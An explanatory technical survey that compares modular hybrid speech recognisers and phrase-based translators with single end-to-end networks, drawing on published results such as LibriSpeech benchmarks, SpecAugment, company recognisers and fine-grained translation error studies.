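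A common method stores the list as a tree of word-pieces. If the list contains "Sainath", split into "sai" and "nath", the search adds a bonus when a partial transcript reaches "sai" and another when it continues to "nath". If the next piece is "gon" instead, as in "Saigon", the search removes the first bonus. *TurboBias* (2025) treats this as shallow fusion with the tree in place of the language model. An N-gram model built from the same list works less well because it also allows many continuations that aren't in any listed phrase.

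In other methods, a trained component uses the list. It can turn each phrase into a vector and attend to the vectors during transcription, or mix the recogniser's probabilities with those of a pointer that may only follow branches of the tree. According to *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025), methods that work one piece at a time often leave names incomplete. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) describes a recogniser for Chinese dialects with an attention component of this kind. Its developers train this component, in effect a separate part, while freezing the rest of the network so that learning to use the list does not damage general accuracy.

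Biasing is widely used commercially. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and Deepgram among the companies that let customers supply phrases or vocabularies, although the companies don't always document how their systems use them. Google's documentation warns of false positives, in which a name appears in the transcript where nobody said it. These errors become more common as the bonus increases.

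For their competition entry, described in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) used a ready-made recogniser to transcribe talks about scientific papers. They extracted keywords from each paper and used a phrase tree to make the recogniser favour them, which lowered the WER from 7.2% to 6.4% without retraining. A separate keyword list for each talk worked better than one list for the whole collection.

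A phrase list restores most of the lexicon's convenience, but it usually gives only a spelling. If a name is not pronounced as it is spelled, the network still has to match the sound to the spelling.

### The theory of intermediate labels

Separate parts can also learn from their own labels, such as the correct phonemes for a recording. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that such labels can greatly reduce the number of examples a system needs. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and their main example is a car avoiding other vehicles.

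Suppose an accident requires the car to miss another vehicle (event z₁) while that vehicle is in a dangerous position (event z₂). Then P(accident) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂). Vehicles directly ahead are close and easy to see, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the car misses them no more often than it misses vehicles in general. This gives P(accident) ≤ P(z₂) · P(z₁). More generally, if a failure requires T events to coincide, and the earlier events make each one at most c times as likely as it is on its own, then

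P(failure) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound on the probability of complete failure is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If only complete failures could be observed, it would take nearly 10¹⁸ examples to expect to see one. With labels for the separate events, the paper's sample-size bound requires only about 16 million examples in which none of the three occurs to show, with 95% confidence, that each is rarer than one in a million.

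The argument requires the events to be nearly independent and someone to label each of them. It also assumes that the system almost never fails while all its parts work. These conditions suit a camera and a radar that back each other up, since both would have to miss the same car. In a speech recogniser, however, one wrong phoneme or missing lexicon entry can be enough to spoil a word, so the parts' error rates roughly add up instead of multiplying. Failures are also far more tolerable in speech recognition, and a recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong makes errors within a few dozen words.

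In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) argues on different grounds that parts can obstruct each other's training. He built a network with 94 weights that takes one of ten numbers, passes it through a layer of four units and returns the same number. One such module was easy to train. When he stacked several and trained them together, each additional module multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

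He also put these modules on top of a network that recognised 99.3% of handwritten digits. With two added modules, only three of ten runs learned to tell all ten digits apart, and with four, none did. He argues that the runs failed because each module's correction passes through all the later modules, so no module receives useful guidance while they are all untrained.

Glasmachers chose the task to stress joint training. He says his broader claim about its limits remains unproven, and that he has no general method for training modules separately. His result shows that joint training can fail, but not that it fails on speech, since speech recognisers now train jointly through many more layers than his examples had.

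More recent theory concerns a learner that applies the same rule T times in a row, as a language model does when it reasons step by step. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data shows every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not grow with T, provided the rule comes from a class of limited complexity. If the data shows only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T, and for some classes it grows that fast. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, some simple rules are easy to learn from intermediate steps but computationally hard to learn from final answers.

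Intermediate labels don't always help, though. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which every candidate rule gives the same final answer after two steps, so learning the final answer takes no examples, while learning the rule takes many. Training a phoneme recogniser can similarly waste effort on distinctions that never change a word. The paper's theorems also assume correct labels, but phoneme labels usually came from older recognisers and may be wrong. Finally, the theorems concern one repeated rule, not a chain of different parts, so they apply to speech only by analogy.

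### Putting text into a single network

Defenders of single networks reply that these networks can now learn from text during training. Engineers can have a speech synthesiser read text aloud and train the network on the result, as Google did with numbers. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that synthetic speech considerably improved attention models with little training data, although these models still did worse than hybrids. *Boosting CTC-Based ASR Using LLM-Based Intermediate Loss Regularization* (2025) describes another method, which connects a large language model to a CTC network during training and penalises the CTC network when the language model cannot predict the transcript from the CTC network's internal signals. After training, the recogniser runs without the language model.

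Speech LLMs take this furthest, because they start from a model already trained on enormous amounts of text. In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pretraining makes a separate language model unnecessary. They trained on 25,000 hours of English speech and used Alibaba's Qwen2 language models both as the core of a speech LLM and as a separate model combined with a CTC network by shallow fusion.

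| Size of language model | Speech LLM alone | Speech LLM with CTC scores added | CTC network with shallow fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.88% | 6.14% | 5.84% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.62% | 6.06% | 5.78% |
| 7 billion | 6.13% | 6.05% | 5.73% |

Shallow fusion had the lowest WER at every size, although the speech LLM alone closed much of the gap as it grew. With a smaller set of word-pieces fitted to the transcripts, the middle-sized speech LLM with CTC scores matched shallow fusion at 5.80%. An ordinary attention network trained only on the recordings, also with CTC scores, reached 5.93%, so the language models' pretraining on text had brought little improvement on this kind of speech.

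The order reversed on a public set of eight tests, several of them unlike the training data. The smallest speech LLM averaged 10.3% and shallow fusion 11.1%, and the speech LLM's advantage came from unfamiliar material such as meetings and earnings calls. Schmitt and colleagues don't know why. They had tuned the outside language model to the original training transcripts and did not replace it with one suited to the new subjects, so the comparison did not test the main advantage of a separate language model, which is that it can be replaced.

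In *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Futami and Kawahara (2026) trained a speech LLM on 960 hours of audiobooks and adapted it to earnings calls using only text.

| Method | WER on earnings calls | Parameters | Computing time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech LLM alone | 11.2% | 1.4 billion | 0.40 s |
| Language model merged into its weights | 10.6% | 1.4 billion | 0.40 s |
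| Language model rescores finished candidates | 9.8% | 2.4 billion | 0.41 s |
| Shallow fusion | 9.1% | 2.4 billion | 0.49 s |
| Density ratio | 9.0% | 3.4 billion | 0.56 s |

Merging works because the recogniser and the new language model started from the same LLM. Training on earnings-call text changed that LLM's weights slightly, and Futami and Kawahara added a share of those changes to the recogniser. This adds no computation when the recogniser runs, but adding too large a share made recognition collapse. Combining merging with the density ratio gave the lowest WER, 8.8%.

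*A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (Bayoumi, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) still includes subtraction in the scoring formula for its transducer. Subtraction added an improvement of only 0.1 points on the earnings calls, far less than in Google's test, and it required a third model. The outside language model helped more, cutting the errors of a recogniser already built around an LLM by almost a fifth.

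## Do single networks recognise speech better when data and network are equal?

A fair test compares a single network with a hybrid system whose network is equally powerful and is trained on the same recordings, using whole-sentence training. Researchers have run several tests close to this one, and which system did better depended on the year, the amount of data and how well they trained the single network.

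### The 2019 comparison on LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech is a public collection of 960 hours of people reading English books aloud. It has one test set of clear recordings and a harder one with poorer audio. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) describes a hybrid system and an attention network, both built for LibriSpeech at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The paper reports the hybrid's WER at each stage of construction, which shows how far a modular system could improve with all its interfaces in place.

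| Stage of the hybrid system | WER, easier test | WER, harder test | Share of the total fall, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian acoustic model | 8.6% | 22.9% | |
| LSTM acoustic model | 4.4% | 10.0% | 72% |
| Whole-sentence training added | 3.8% | 8.8% | 7% |
| LSTM language model in place of an N-gram | 2.6% | 5.5% | 18% |
| Rescoring with a Transformer language model | 2.3% | 5.0% | 3% |

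(A Transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers.) Every stage kept the lexicon, the tied triphone states and the separate language model, yet the hybrid's WER on the harder test fell by 78%, from 22.9% to 5.0%. The best single network in Prabhavalkar and colleagues' 2023 survey had a WER of 3.7% on this test. The hybrid's reduction of 17.9 points was therefore 93% of the 19.2 points between 22.9% and 3.7%. The share is also 93% on the easier test, where the best single network reached 1.8%.

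One interface, the list of tied states, did need careful handling. Lüscher and colleagues had to choose the number of states before they trained the network. On the harder test, the LSTM system had a WER of 15.9% with 9,000 states, 10.0% with about 12,000 and 12.3% with 20,000. They don't explain why the differences are so large. Training could not correct a bad choice, because it never changed the list. Single networks have a similar setting, the number of subword units, which engineers also choose by trial.

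Lüscher and colleagues then compared basic versions of the two designs. The networks that processed the sound were similar, each with six LSTM layers of about 1,000 units in each direction.

| Training data | Hybrid, easier test | Attention, easier test | Hybrid, harder test | Attention, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 5.8% | 14.7% | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| 960 hours | 4.4% | 4.8% | 10.0% | 15.4% |

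The attention network gained far more from the additional recordings than the hybrid did. Its WER on the easier test fell by 67%, compared with 24% for the hybrid. This fits the idea that joint training helps more when there is more data, although the attention network was still not ahead with 960 hours. The 100-hour set contained only clear speech, so part of the improvement on the harder test came from adding poorer audio.

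The hybrid also had a pronunciation lexicon and a language model trained on extra text, and the attention network in this comparison had neither. LibriSpeech comes with 800 million words of text for training language models, while the transcripts of its recordings contain only 10 million.

This extra text doesn't explain the whole gap. When improved versions of both systems had LSTM language models, the hybrid's WER on the harder test was 5.5% and the attention network's was 9.9%. However, the attention network used shallow fusion without subtracting its internal language model, so it counted word preferences twice.

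Lüscher and colleagues report the attention network's best result inconsistently. They write in the text that a Transformer language model brought its WER to 3.2% and 9.9%, but their results table lists those figures under the LSTM language model and gives 2.8% and 9.3% for the Transformer. The hybrid's lead is 18% and 46% using the table's figures, or 28% and 49% using the text's. They summarise this lead as over 15% and over 40%, which suggests the table is right.

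### Masking parts of the input

The RWTH comparison left out *data augmentation*, which means altering the training recordings to make them more varied. Earlier that year, Park, Chan and colleagues at Google had introduced a very effective form of it in *SpecAugment* (2019). Their method treats the sound as a picture, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. Each time the network trains on a recording, the program blanks out random strips of this picture, and the network has to find the right words from what is left. The stronger setting for LibriSpeech removed two groups of frequency bands, each up to 27 of the 80 bands, and two stretches of time, each up to 100 steps. It also warped the time axis slightly, which made little difference.

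Park and colleagues tested masking on attention networks of several sizes. On the harder LibriSpeech test, with no language model, enlarging the network without masking lowered the WER only from 13.3% to 12.9%. With masking, the small network's WER was 8.3% and the large one's was 7.7%. Training the large network for about 24 days lowered its WER to 6.8%.

Without masking, the networks fitted their training recordings too closely, so extra size and training time did little for new speech. Masking stopped them from fully fitting even the training recordings, and the extra capacity became useful. For the large network, masking alone cut the WER by 40%. The network had no separate parts with or without masking, so this improvement came entirely from better learning.

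With this result, a single network outperformed the best earlier hybrid, which had a WER of 7.5% on the same test. Adding a language model lowered the attention network's WER further, to 5.8%. Lüscher and colleagues' hybrid then achieved a lower WER, 5.0%, without augmentation.

Hybrids can use masking as well. In *The RWTH ASR System for TED-LIUM Release 2*, Zhou, Michel and colleagues (2020) applied it to a hybrid trained on 207 hours of talks. Its WER fell from 9.8% to 9.1%, a relative reduction of only 7%. Unlike Park and colleagues, they didn't enlarge the network or train it for longer, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

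The hybrid's interface may also have limited the benefit of training with masks. Its network learns to identify a tied state at each frame, and a state lasts only a few frames. A long mask can hide several states completely, leaving little evidence for the labels the network must predict. A word-piece covers more sound, so part of it is more likely to remain audible. Masks of up to 10 frames worked best for the hybrid, while masks of up to 30 frames gave a WER of 9.4%.

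Masking didn't immediately settle which approach was better, though. With a strong language model, Zhou and colleagues' hybrid had an error rate of 5.6% on their test set, compared with 8.1% for the best single network they cite.

By the time of Prabhavalkar and colleagues' survey, single networks had the lowest error rates on both standard benchmarks. The best single network trained on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls had a WER of 5.4%, compared with 6.6% for the best hybrid. On LibriSpeech's two test sets, the rates were 1.8% and 3.7% for single networks and 2.3% and 4.9% for hybrids.

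Prabhavalkar and colleagues trace the progress of single networks to three developments. Masking brought a large gain in 2019. New encoders followed, including the Transformer and the Conformer. Researchers also had about 60,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, and using such recordings brought a further gain on LibriSpeech in 2021. They could train a network on the recordings before it learned to transcribe, or have an existing recogniser write the missing transcripts.

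On the harder LibriSpeech test, Park and colleagues' attention network with a language model had an error rate of 9.8% without masking and 5.8% with it, and the survey's best single network reached 3.7%. By this rough calculation, masking, together with the larger networks and longer training it made worthwhile, accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall. The new encoders, the unlabelled recordings and any other later changes account for the rest. All of these systems were already single networks, so none of the progress came from removing more interfaces.

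Computing power also affects the comparison. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the best single networks usually need orders of magnitude more passes through the training data than comparable classical systems.

### The same encoder in different systems

Comparing record results from different laboratories can't show how much is due to a system's design and how much to the effort that went into it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at Facebook addressed this problem in *Benchmarking LF-MMI, CTC and RNN-T Criteria for Streaming ASR* by training three systems with the same encoder design on the same social media videos: a hybrid with lattice-free MMI, a CTC network and a transducer. The encoder contains most of a recogniser's parameters, about 75 million in this case. The hybrid and the CTC network used a lexicon and a separate N-gram language model, while the transducer used neither.

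Lattice-free MMI trains a hybrid on whole sentences, so this comparison is close to a fair test. The hybrid also had no hand-made pronunciations to help it, because its states stood for letters in context instead of phonemes.

| Language | Hours of training data | CTC's WER relative to the hybrid's | Transducer's WER relative to the hybrid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 14,000 | 5.3% higher | 1.9% lower |
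| Spanish | 7,200 | 1.4% lower | 11.2% lower |
| Hindi | 6,700, shared with Indian English | 2.9% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Indian English | 6,700, shared with Hindi | 0.3% lower | 2.1% lower |
| Thai (character errors) | 5,100 | 3.6% higher | 7.9% lower |
| Vietnamese | 4,200 | 2.6% higher | 2.6% lower |
| Turkish | 3,100 | 2.9% higher | 6.5% lower |

Each figure averages three test sets with different amounts of noise. The transducer did better than the hybrid in every language, by about 6% on average. It also did better in 19 of the 21 separate tests, all except those on the noisiest Vietnamese and Turkish recordings.

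Its advantage did not grow with the amount of data, and was smallest for US English, which had the most. The languages differ in too many ways for this result to refute the idea that joint training needs a lot of data, but the result does not support that idea above 3,000 hours.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transducer won because each of its outputs depends on the labels before it. They also started its encoder from a network they had trained frame by frame for the modular hybrid system. In a test on clear Turkish recordings, this lowered the transducer's WER from 17.7% to 17.0%. When they trained on larger batches, the gain was smaller, from 17.1% to 16.8%.

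Bayoumi and colleagues at RWTH made a similar comparison in 2025 with a modern encoder, a 12-layer Conformer. They trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and used masking for every system. One system was a *factored hybrid*, which predicts each phoneme together with the one before it and so needs no decision tree to tie states.

| System | Output | Outside language model | WER, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
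| CTC | Phonemes | N-gram | 6.6% |
| Hybrid with one model per phoneme | Phonemes | N-gram | 6.5% |
| Transducer | Phonemes | N-gram | 6.3% |
| Factored hybrid | Phonemes | N-gram | 6.0% |
| Attention network | Subwords | None | 5.4% |

The CTC network and the transducer were modular in this experiment, because both used a lexicon and a separate language model. The only end-to-end system, the attention network, had the lowest WER even without extra text. It was also larger, with 98 million parameters against about 75 million, and its training took 145 passes through the data, while the factored hybrid's took 35, not counting the training of the network that supplied its alignments.

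Stronger language models, in this case Transformers, removed the difference. The factored hybrid had a WER of 4.2% and the attention network 4.4%, while on the development set the hybrid had 3.9% and the attention network 3.8%. Bayoumi and colleagues had given the hybrid an extra round of whole-sentence training for this test and corrected the attention network for its internal language model. The hybrid had lost the lead of 40% or more that it held in 2019, but the attention network had not gained a lead of its own.

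The factored hybrid also lets researchers test a single interface. Raissi and colleagues compared it with an ordinary hybrid on 300 hours of Switchboard. Dropping the tied states lowered the WER from 13.9% to 13.5%, but the factored hybrid had made 87 passes through the data and the ordinary one only 20. For the 13.5% result, the training labels came from alignments made by an elaborate older recogniser. When the alignments came instead from a network trained from scratch, the WER rose to 15.0%, so the separate alignment step helped in this case, although it was a nuisance to build.

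### Company recognisers

Companies compared the two designs on much larger collections of speech. They had developed their hybrid systems for years, so beating one was stronger evidence than beating a university baseline. But companies rarely matched the two systems in size or training data.

In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained an attention network on 12,500 hours of Google voice searches and improved it step by step.

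| Change to the attention network | WER on voice search |
|---|---|
| First version, writing letters | 9.2% |
| Word-pieces instead of letters | 9.0% |
| Attention to several parts of the recording at once | 8.0% |
| Processors update the network in step with one another | 7.7% |
| Training sometimes uses the network's own earlier outputs | 7.1% |
| Less confident target labels | 6.7% |
| Training to reduce word errors | 5.8% |
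| Separate language model rescores the best candidates | 5.6% |
| **Google's modular production system, with the same kind of rescoring** | **6.7%** |

The first version was a single network without a lexicon, and its WER was 37% higher than the modular system's. The last version's WER was 16% lower than the modular system's. Almost all the steps between the two versions were better ways to build or train the network, but the final step brought back a separate part. The attention network also had a lower WER on dictation, at 4.1% compared with 5.0% for the modular system.

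The attention network overtook the production system only after being trained to reduce word errors. Training usually raises the probability of each correct label. Here it instead lowers the expected number of word errors, which is the average across the network's best few transcripts of a recording, weighted by their probabilities. If one transcript has no errors and a probability of 0.6, and another has two errors and a probability of 0.4, the expected number is 0.8. Training lowers this number by moving probability from the second transcript to the first. Hybrid systems had long used whole-sentence objectives of this kind, and the production system had one too.

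Google's phone recogniser has a similar history. When Sainath and colleagues trained the transducer on voice searches alone, its WER was 6.8%, against 6.3% for the modular server system. Adding telephone calls, YouTube videos and speech recorded at a distance, with each recording labelled by source, lowered it only to 6.6%. Adding foreign accents raised it to 6.7%. They then kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, constant instead of reducing it during training. That change alone lowered the WER to 6.2%, slightly below the server system's. The transducer had already done better on searches containing numbers, with a WER of 10.1% against 13.3%.

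Microsoft's results show how much the outcome depends on which two systems are compared. *Improving RNN Transducer Modeling for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) describes a transducer that matched a hybrid with a 5 GB language model, but that hybrid had been trained only frame by frame. In *Developing RNN-T Models Surpassing High-Performance Hybrid Models with Customization Capability* (2020), Li, Zhao and colleagues used a much stronger hybrid. They trained both designs on 65,000 hours of speech and tested them on 13 uses, from voice assistants to distant microphones.

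| System | Future sound available to the encoder | Parameters | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with a plain LSTM | None | 30 million | 11.49% |
| Transducer | None | 62 million | 11.25% |
| Hybrid with an improved LSTM | 480 ms | 63 million | 9.34% |
| Transducer | 720 ms | 62 million | 9.81% |
| Larger transducer | 360 ms | 147 million | 9.05% |
| Larger transducer | 720 ms | 147 million | 8.88% |

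Among the systems that did not use future sound, the transducer's WER was 2% lower than the hybrid's, but it had twice as many parameters. Among those that did, the hybrid's WER was 5% lower than that of a transducer of nearly the same size. Two transducers with about 90 million parameters roughly matched the hybrid, with WERs of 9.27% and 9.33%, and the best one with 147 million had a WER 5% lower than the hybrid's. The hybrid's parameter count excludes its language model, which took up about 5 GB, so the 147-million-parameter transducer was still smaller overall.

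Training methods had much larger effects than the choice of design. The plain hybrid's WER was 14.75% after frame-by-frame training. Whole-sentence training lowered it to 13.01%, and training it to imitate a stronger network lowered it to 11.49%. The drop from 14.75% to 11.49% is a 22% reduction, whereas the hybrid and the transducer then differed by 2%.

The transducer also needed word timings from the older approach. A medium-sized transducer that started from random values had a WER of 10.55%. When Li and colleagues first trained its encoder to identify the word-piece at each moment, using the known start and end times of the words, the WER fell to 9.33%. Starting the encoder with CTC, which doesn't need those times, gave only 10.40%. They concluded that the transducer's encoder works much like the acoustic model of a hybrid, and that using the alignment helps training avoid implausible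 paths. Without it, the transducer's WER would have been clearly higher than the hybrid's.

### The effect of more recordings

Nguyen and colleagues found that a hybrid does worse with an unsuitable language model. They also tested what each design gains from training on other kinds of recordings. They trained systems first on one kind of speech and then on all four kinds together. The hybrid had a suitable language model for each test, and the attention network in this table output whole words.

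| Test speech | Hybrid, matching data only | Hybrid, all data | Attention, matching data only | Attention, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 18.3% | 18.3% | 22.4% | 18.5% |
| Lectures | 10.5% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Audiobooks | 5.9% | 5.8% | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| Broadcast news | 12.8% | 11.6% | 23.9% | 11.9% |

Adding lectures and audiobooks to the training data did not improve the hybrid's recognition of telephone calls, but it cut the attention network's WER on them by 17%. Nguyen and colleagues think that the attention network learns longer patterns, which carry over better from one kind of speech to another. A simpler explanation is that the hybrid already had a lexicon and a language model for telephone calls, while the attention network had to learn English words from transcripts, and transcripts of any kind of speech help with that. In either case, a company with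 large and varied speech collections benefits more from them with a single network.

Single networks can do much worse than hybrids when training data is scarce. Bayerl and Riedhammer (2019), in *A Comparison of Hybrid and End-to-End Models for Syllable Recognition*, trained both a hybrid and a CTC network on 46 hours of German conversations about travel and appointments. Measured in syllables rather than words, the error rate was 10.0% for the hybrid and 29.8% for the CTC network.

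Bayerl and Riedhammer gave their hybrid a pronunciation lexicon but built its language model from only the same training transcripts. When they replaced that model with one that contained only the frequency of each syllable, the hybrid's error rate rose to 35.2%, higher than the CTC network's. So the hybrid's advantage on this small collection depended on a separate model of syllable sequences, even without additional text. The result is specific to CTC, which treats its outputs as independent given the sound, and the network was small.

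Other developers used far larger collections of speech. Baidu trained Deep Speech 2 (2015), an early single network that used CTC, on about 12,000 hours of English speech. OpenAI trained Whisper (2022), an attention network, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. These systems show that single networks can make use of enormous collections, but without a modular recogniser trained on the same recordings, they aren't evidence that a modular design would have done worse.

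By 2026, comparisons largely left out the lexicon and the hidden Markov model. That year, Schmitt and colleagues compared a speech LLM with a CTC network that used a separate language model, and found that which was more accurate depended on the speech.

### What removing the interfaces can explain

The best estimate of the direct effect comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose transducer had a WER 2 to 11% lower than that of a well-trained hybrid with the same encoder. Lüscher and colleagues' hybrid reached a WER of 5.0% on LibriSpeech, 17.9 points lower than its Gaussian version. An 11% reduction would lower that 5.0% by about another half a point.

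Even the 2 to 11% may overstate the effect of joint training, because the transducer also replaced the hybrid's N-gram language model with a neural prediction network. In Lüscher and colleagues' hybrid, switching from an N-gram to a neural language model cut the WER on the harder test by 37%, while the language model remained separate. A hybrid with a neural language model might therefore have matched Zhang and colleagues' transducer, but they left such models out to keep the comparison simple.

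The estimate may also be too low. Equal-data tests compare the two designs on the same recordings with much the same training methods, but the single networks gained more from masking and from mixed collections of speech. If the old interfaces made it harder for hybrids to use these improvements, then part of the gain from better learning and more data depended on removing the interfaces. No experiment has measured that part. It would require giving a hybrid the same increases in network size, training time and varied recordings that the single networks received, and Zhou and colleagues' test of masking kept network size and training time fixed.

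## Do single networks translate better at every amount of data?

Translation experiments partly show how much the old interfaces kept modular systems from using better networks. In 2014, researchers put a neural network inside a modular translation system and tested it at two points in the system.

### A neural score inside the old translators

Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, added a network that predicts each English word from the three English words before it and a window of 11 words in the foreign sentence. An N-gram model would need counts of 15-word sequences to do the same, and such sequences are far too rare to count. The window was centred on the foreign word that the word alignment linked to the English word being predicted.

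The rest of the system used hierarchical translation, a variant of phrase-based translation in which phrases can have gaps that other phrases fill. Devlin and colleagues tested a simple version and a strong one with tens of thousands of extra scores, which they had refined over several years.

| BLEU, four reference translations | Without the new networks | With them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English, simple system | 43.4 | 49.7 | 6.3 |
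| Arabic–English, strong system | 49.8 | 52.8 | 3.0 |
| Chinese–English, simple system | 30.1 | 32.2 | 2.1 |
| Chinese–English, strong system | 33.4 | 34.7 | 1.3 |

For Arabic, the networks improved translation about as much as all the other refinements combined. The networks would have moved the simple system from tenth place to first in a 2012 evaluation with 11 entrants.

Most of the system remained modular, with separate steps for word alignment, phrase extraction and tuning, and an N-gram language model trained on five billion words of English. The networks learned to predict words in human translations rather than to improve the system's final output.

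Devlin and colleagues also compared two ways of using their main network. On Arabic web forums, the strong system scored 41.3. The score rose to 41.6 when the network only rescored the system's 1,000 best finished translations, and to 42.9 when the search used the network while building translations. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared if the network was used only after the search had discarded the other candidates. The strong system already used another neural language model for rescoring. Without that model, the gains were 1.5 points from rescoring with the main network and 2.6 points from using it during the search.

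The modular design had a real disadvantage, because its search could not use every kind of network. To reduce computation, the search tracked only a few words at the edges of each partial translation. A recurrent network's score depends on every earlier word, so it did not fit into this search and could only rescore finished candidates. Modular systems could still use better learned models, but they could use the most capable ones only for rescoring, where those models helped least.

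### Whole networks against phrase-based systems

The broadest early comparison of the two designs used United Nations documents. In *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) built systems for all 30 directions between Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They trained both designs on the same 11.4 million sentences, each available in all six languages, and tested them on 4,000 sentences from later documents. The phrase-based system had extra models of word order and word classes, but no neural component and no additional text. The single network was an attention encoder-decoder trained for eight days on one graphics card.

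The network did as well or better in every direction except French to Spanish. It led by 7 to 9 BLEU points when one of the languages was Chinese, and its lead was also large for Arabic. Some other directions were close. For French to English and Russian to English, a hierarchical system beat the network at first, and the network improved only with further training. The network's scores came from combining four saved versions of it, which raised them by up to 2 points. Averaging the parameters of eight versions into one network worked almost as well.

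Google's switch to a single network the same year is better known, mostly for the claim that it reduced translation errors by 60%. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They used 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each translation direction.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator | Share of the gap closed |
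|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The 60% is roughly the share of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators that the network closed, not a count of errors. The ratings rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the six-point scale, a clear improvement in all six directions. But the percentage depends heavily on how the raters scored the human translations, which fell well short of 6.

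The network had eight encoder and eight decoder layers, and a public English–French version took six days to train on 96 graphics processors. On a public English-to-German test set, an early attention network scored 16.5 BLEU, a phrase-based system 20.7 and Google's network 24.6. The 8-point gap between the two neural systems came from deeper networks, word-pieces and better training, not from removing interfaces, since both were single networks. Without those improvements, the phrase-based system would still have been ahead.

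Wu and colleagues also tested one of the main arguments for single networks, that developers can train them directly for the quality of the final output. They trained their English–French networks further to raise BLEU, which rose from 40.4 to 41.2, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this step out of the production system. Developers can train a single network for any measure they choose, but this helps only as far as the measure reflects what readers want.

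### Which errors disappeared

BLEU and average ratings don't show what the networks did better. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) had two annotators mark the errors in 100 news sentences translated from English into Croatian. Croatian has fairly free word order and many endings for number, gender and case, which have to agree between words. All the systems learned from the same 4.8 million sentence pairs. The phrase-based system also had extra Croatian text and a neural score like Devlin and colleagues', so it was not outdated.

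A third system was phrase-based but "factored", which means that it produced a grammatical label along with each Croatian word.

| Words marked as wrong, both annotators | Phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 370 | 276 | 102 |
| Word order | 84 | 64 | 22 |
| Mistranslation | 289 | 230 | 197 |
| Omission | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| All errors | 1,010 | 809 | 469 |

The network's translations had 54% fewer wrong words than the phrase-based system's. They had 47% fewer errors, 310 instead of 581, when each error was counted once regardless of how many words it covered. The two annotators agreed only moderately on individual sentences, but they ranked the three systems in the same order.

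Agreement and word-order errors fell by more than 70%, while mistranslations fell by about a third. The interface between the phrase-based system's components explains part of this. A phrase table stores Croatian words with their endings already fixed, and its scores don't depend on the rest of the sentence. If the verb that determines a noun's case lies outside the phrase, only the system's other scores can favour the right ending, and most of them also cover just a few words. The factored system added grammatical labels to the interface, which reduced agreement errors by about a third as much as the network did without labels.

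According to *Continuous Space Reordering Models for Phrase-based MT* (2018), the phrase-based search could also reorder words only within a window of six, while a single network has no such limit. The window may have contributed to the network's large lead for Chinese, where words often have to move a long way, but it was probably not the main cause. Hierarchical systems can move words farther, yet in Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues' tests they achieved less than half of the network's improvement between Chinese and English.

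Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, tested difficult grammar more directly. They wrote 108 short English sentences that each need a particular change of structure in French, and three native speakers judged whether each system made that change. One phrase-based system learned from the same 12 million sentence pairs as the network, and another had 406 million words of additional French. Both phrase-based systems included Devlin and colleagues' neural score.

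| | Phrase-based, same data | Phrase-based, extra French | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings and agreement | 16% | 16% | 72% |
| Structures that depend on a particular word | 42% | 46% | 52% |
| Other sentence structure | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| All 108 sentences | 31% | 32% | 53% |
| BLEU on ordinary news | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 |

The extra French text nearly closed the gap in BLEU but barely helped with the difficult sentences. A language model that uses only five words at a time can't learn connections between words farther apart, however much text it is trained on.

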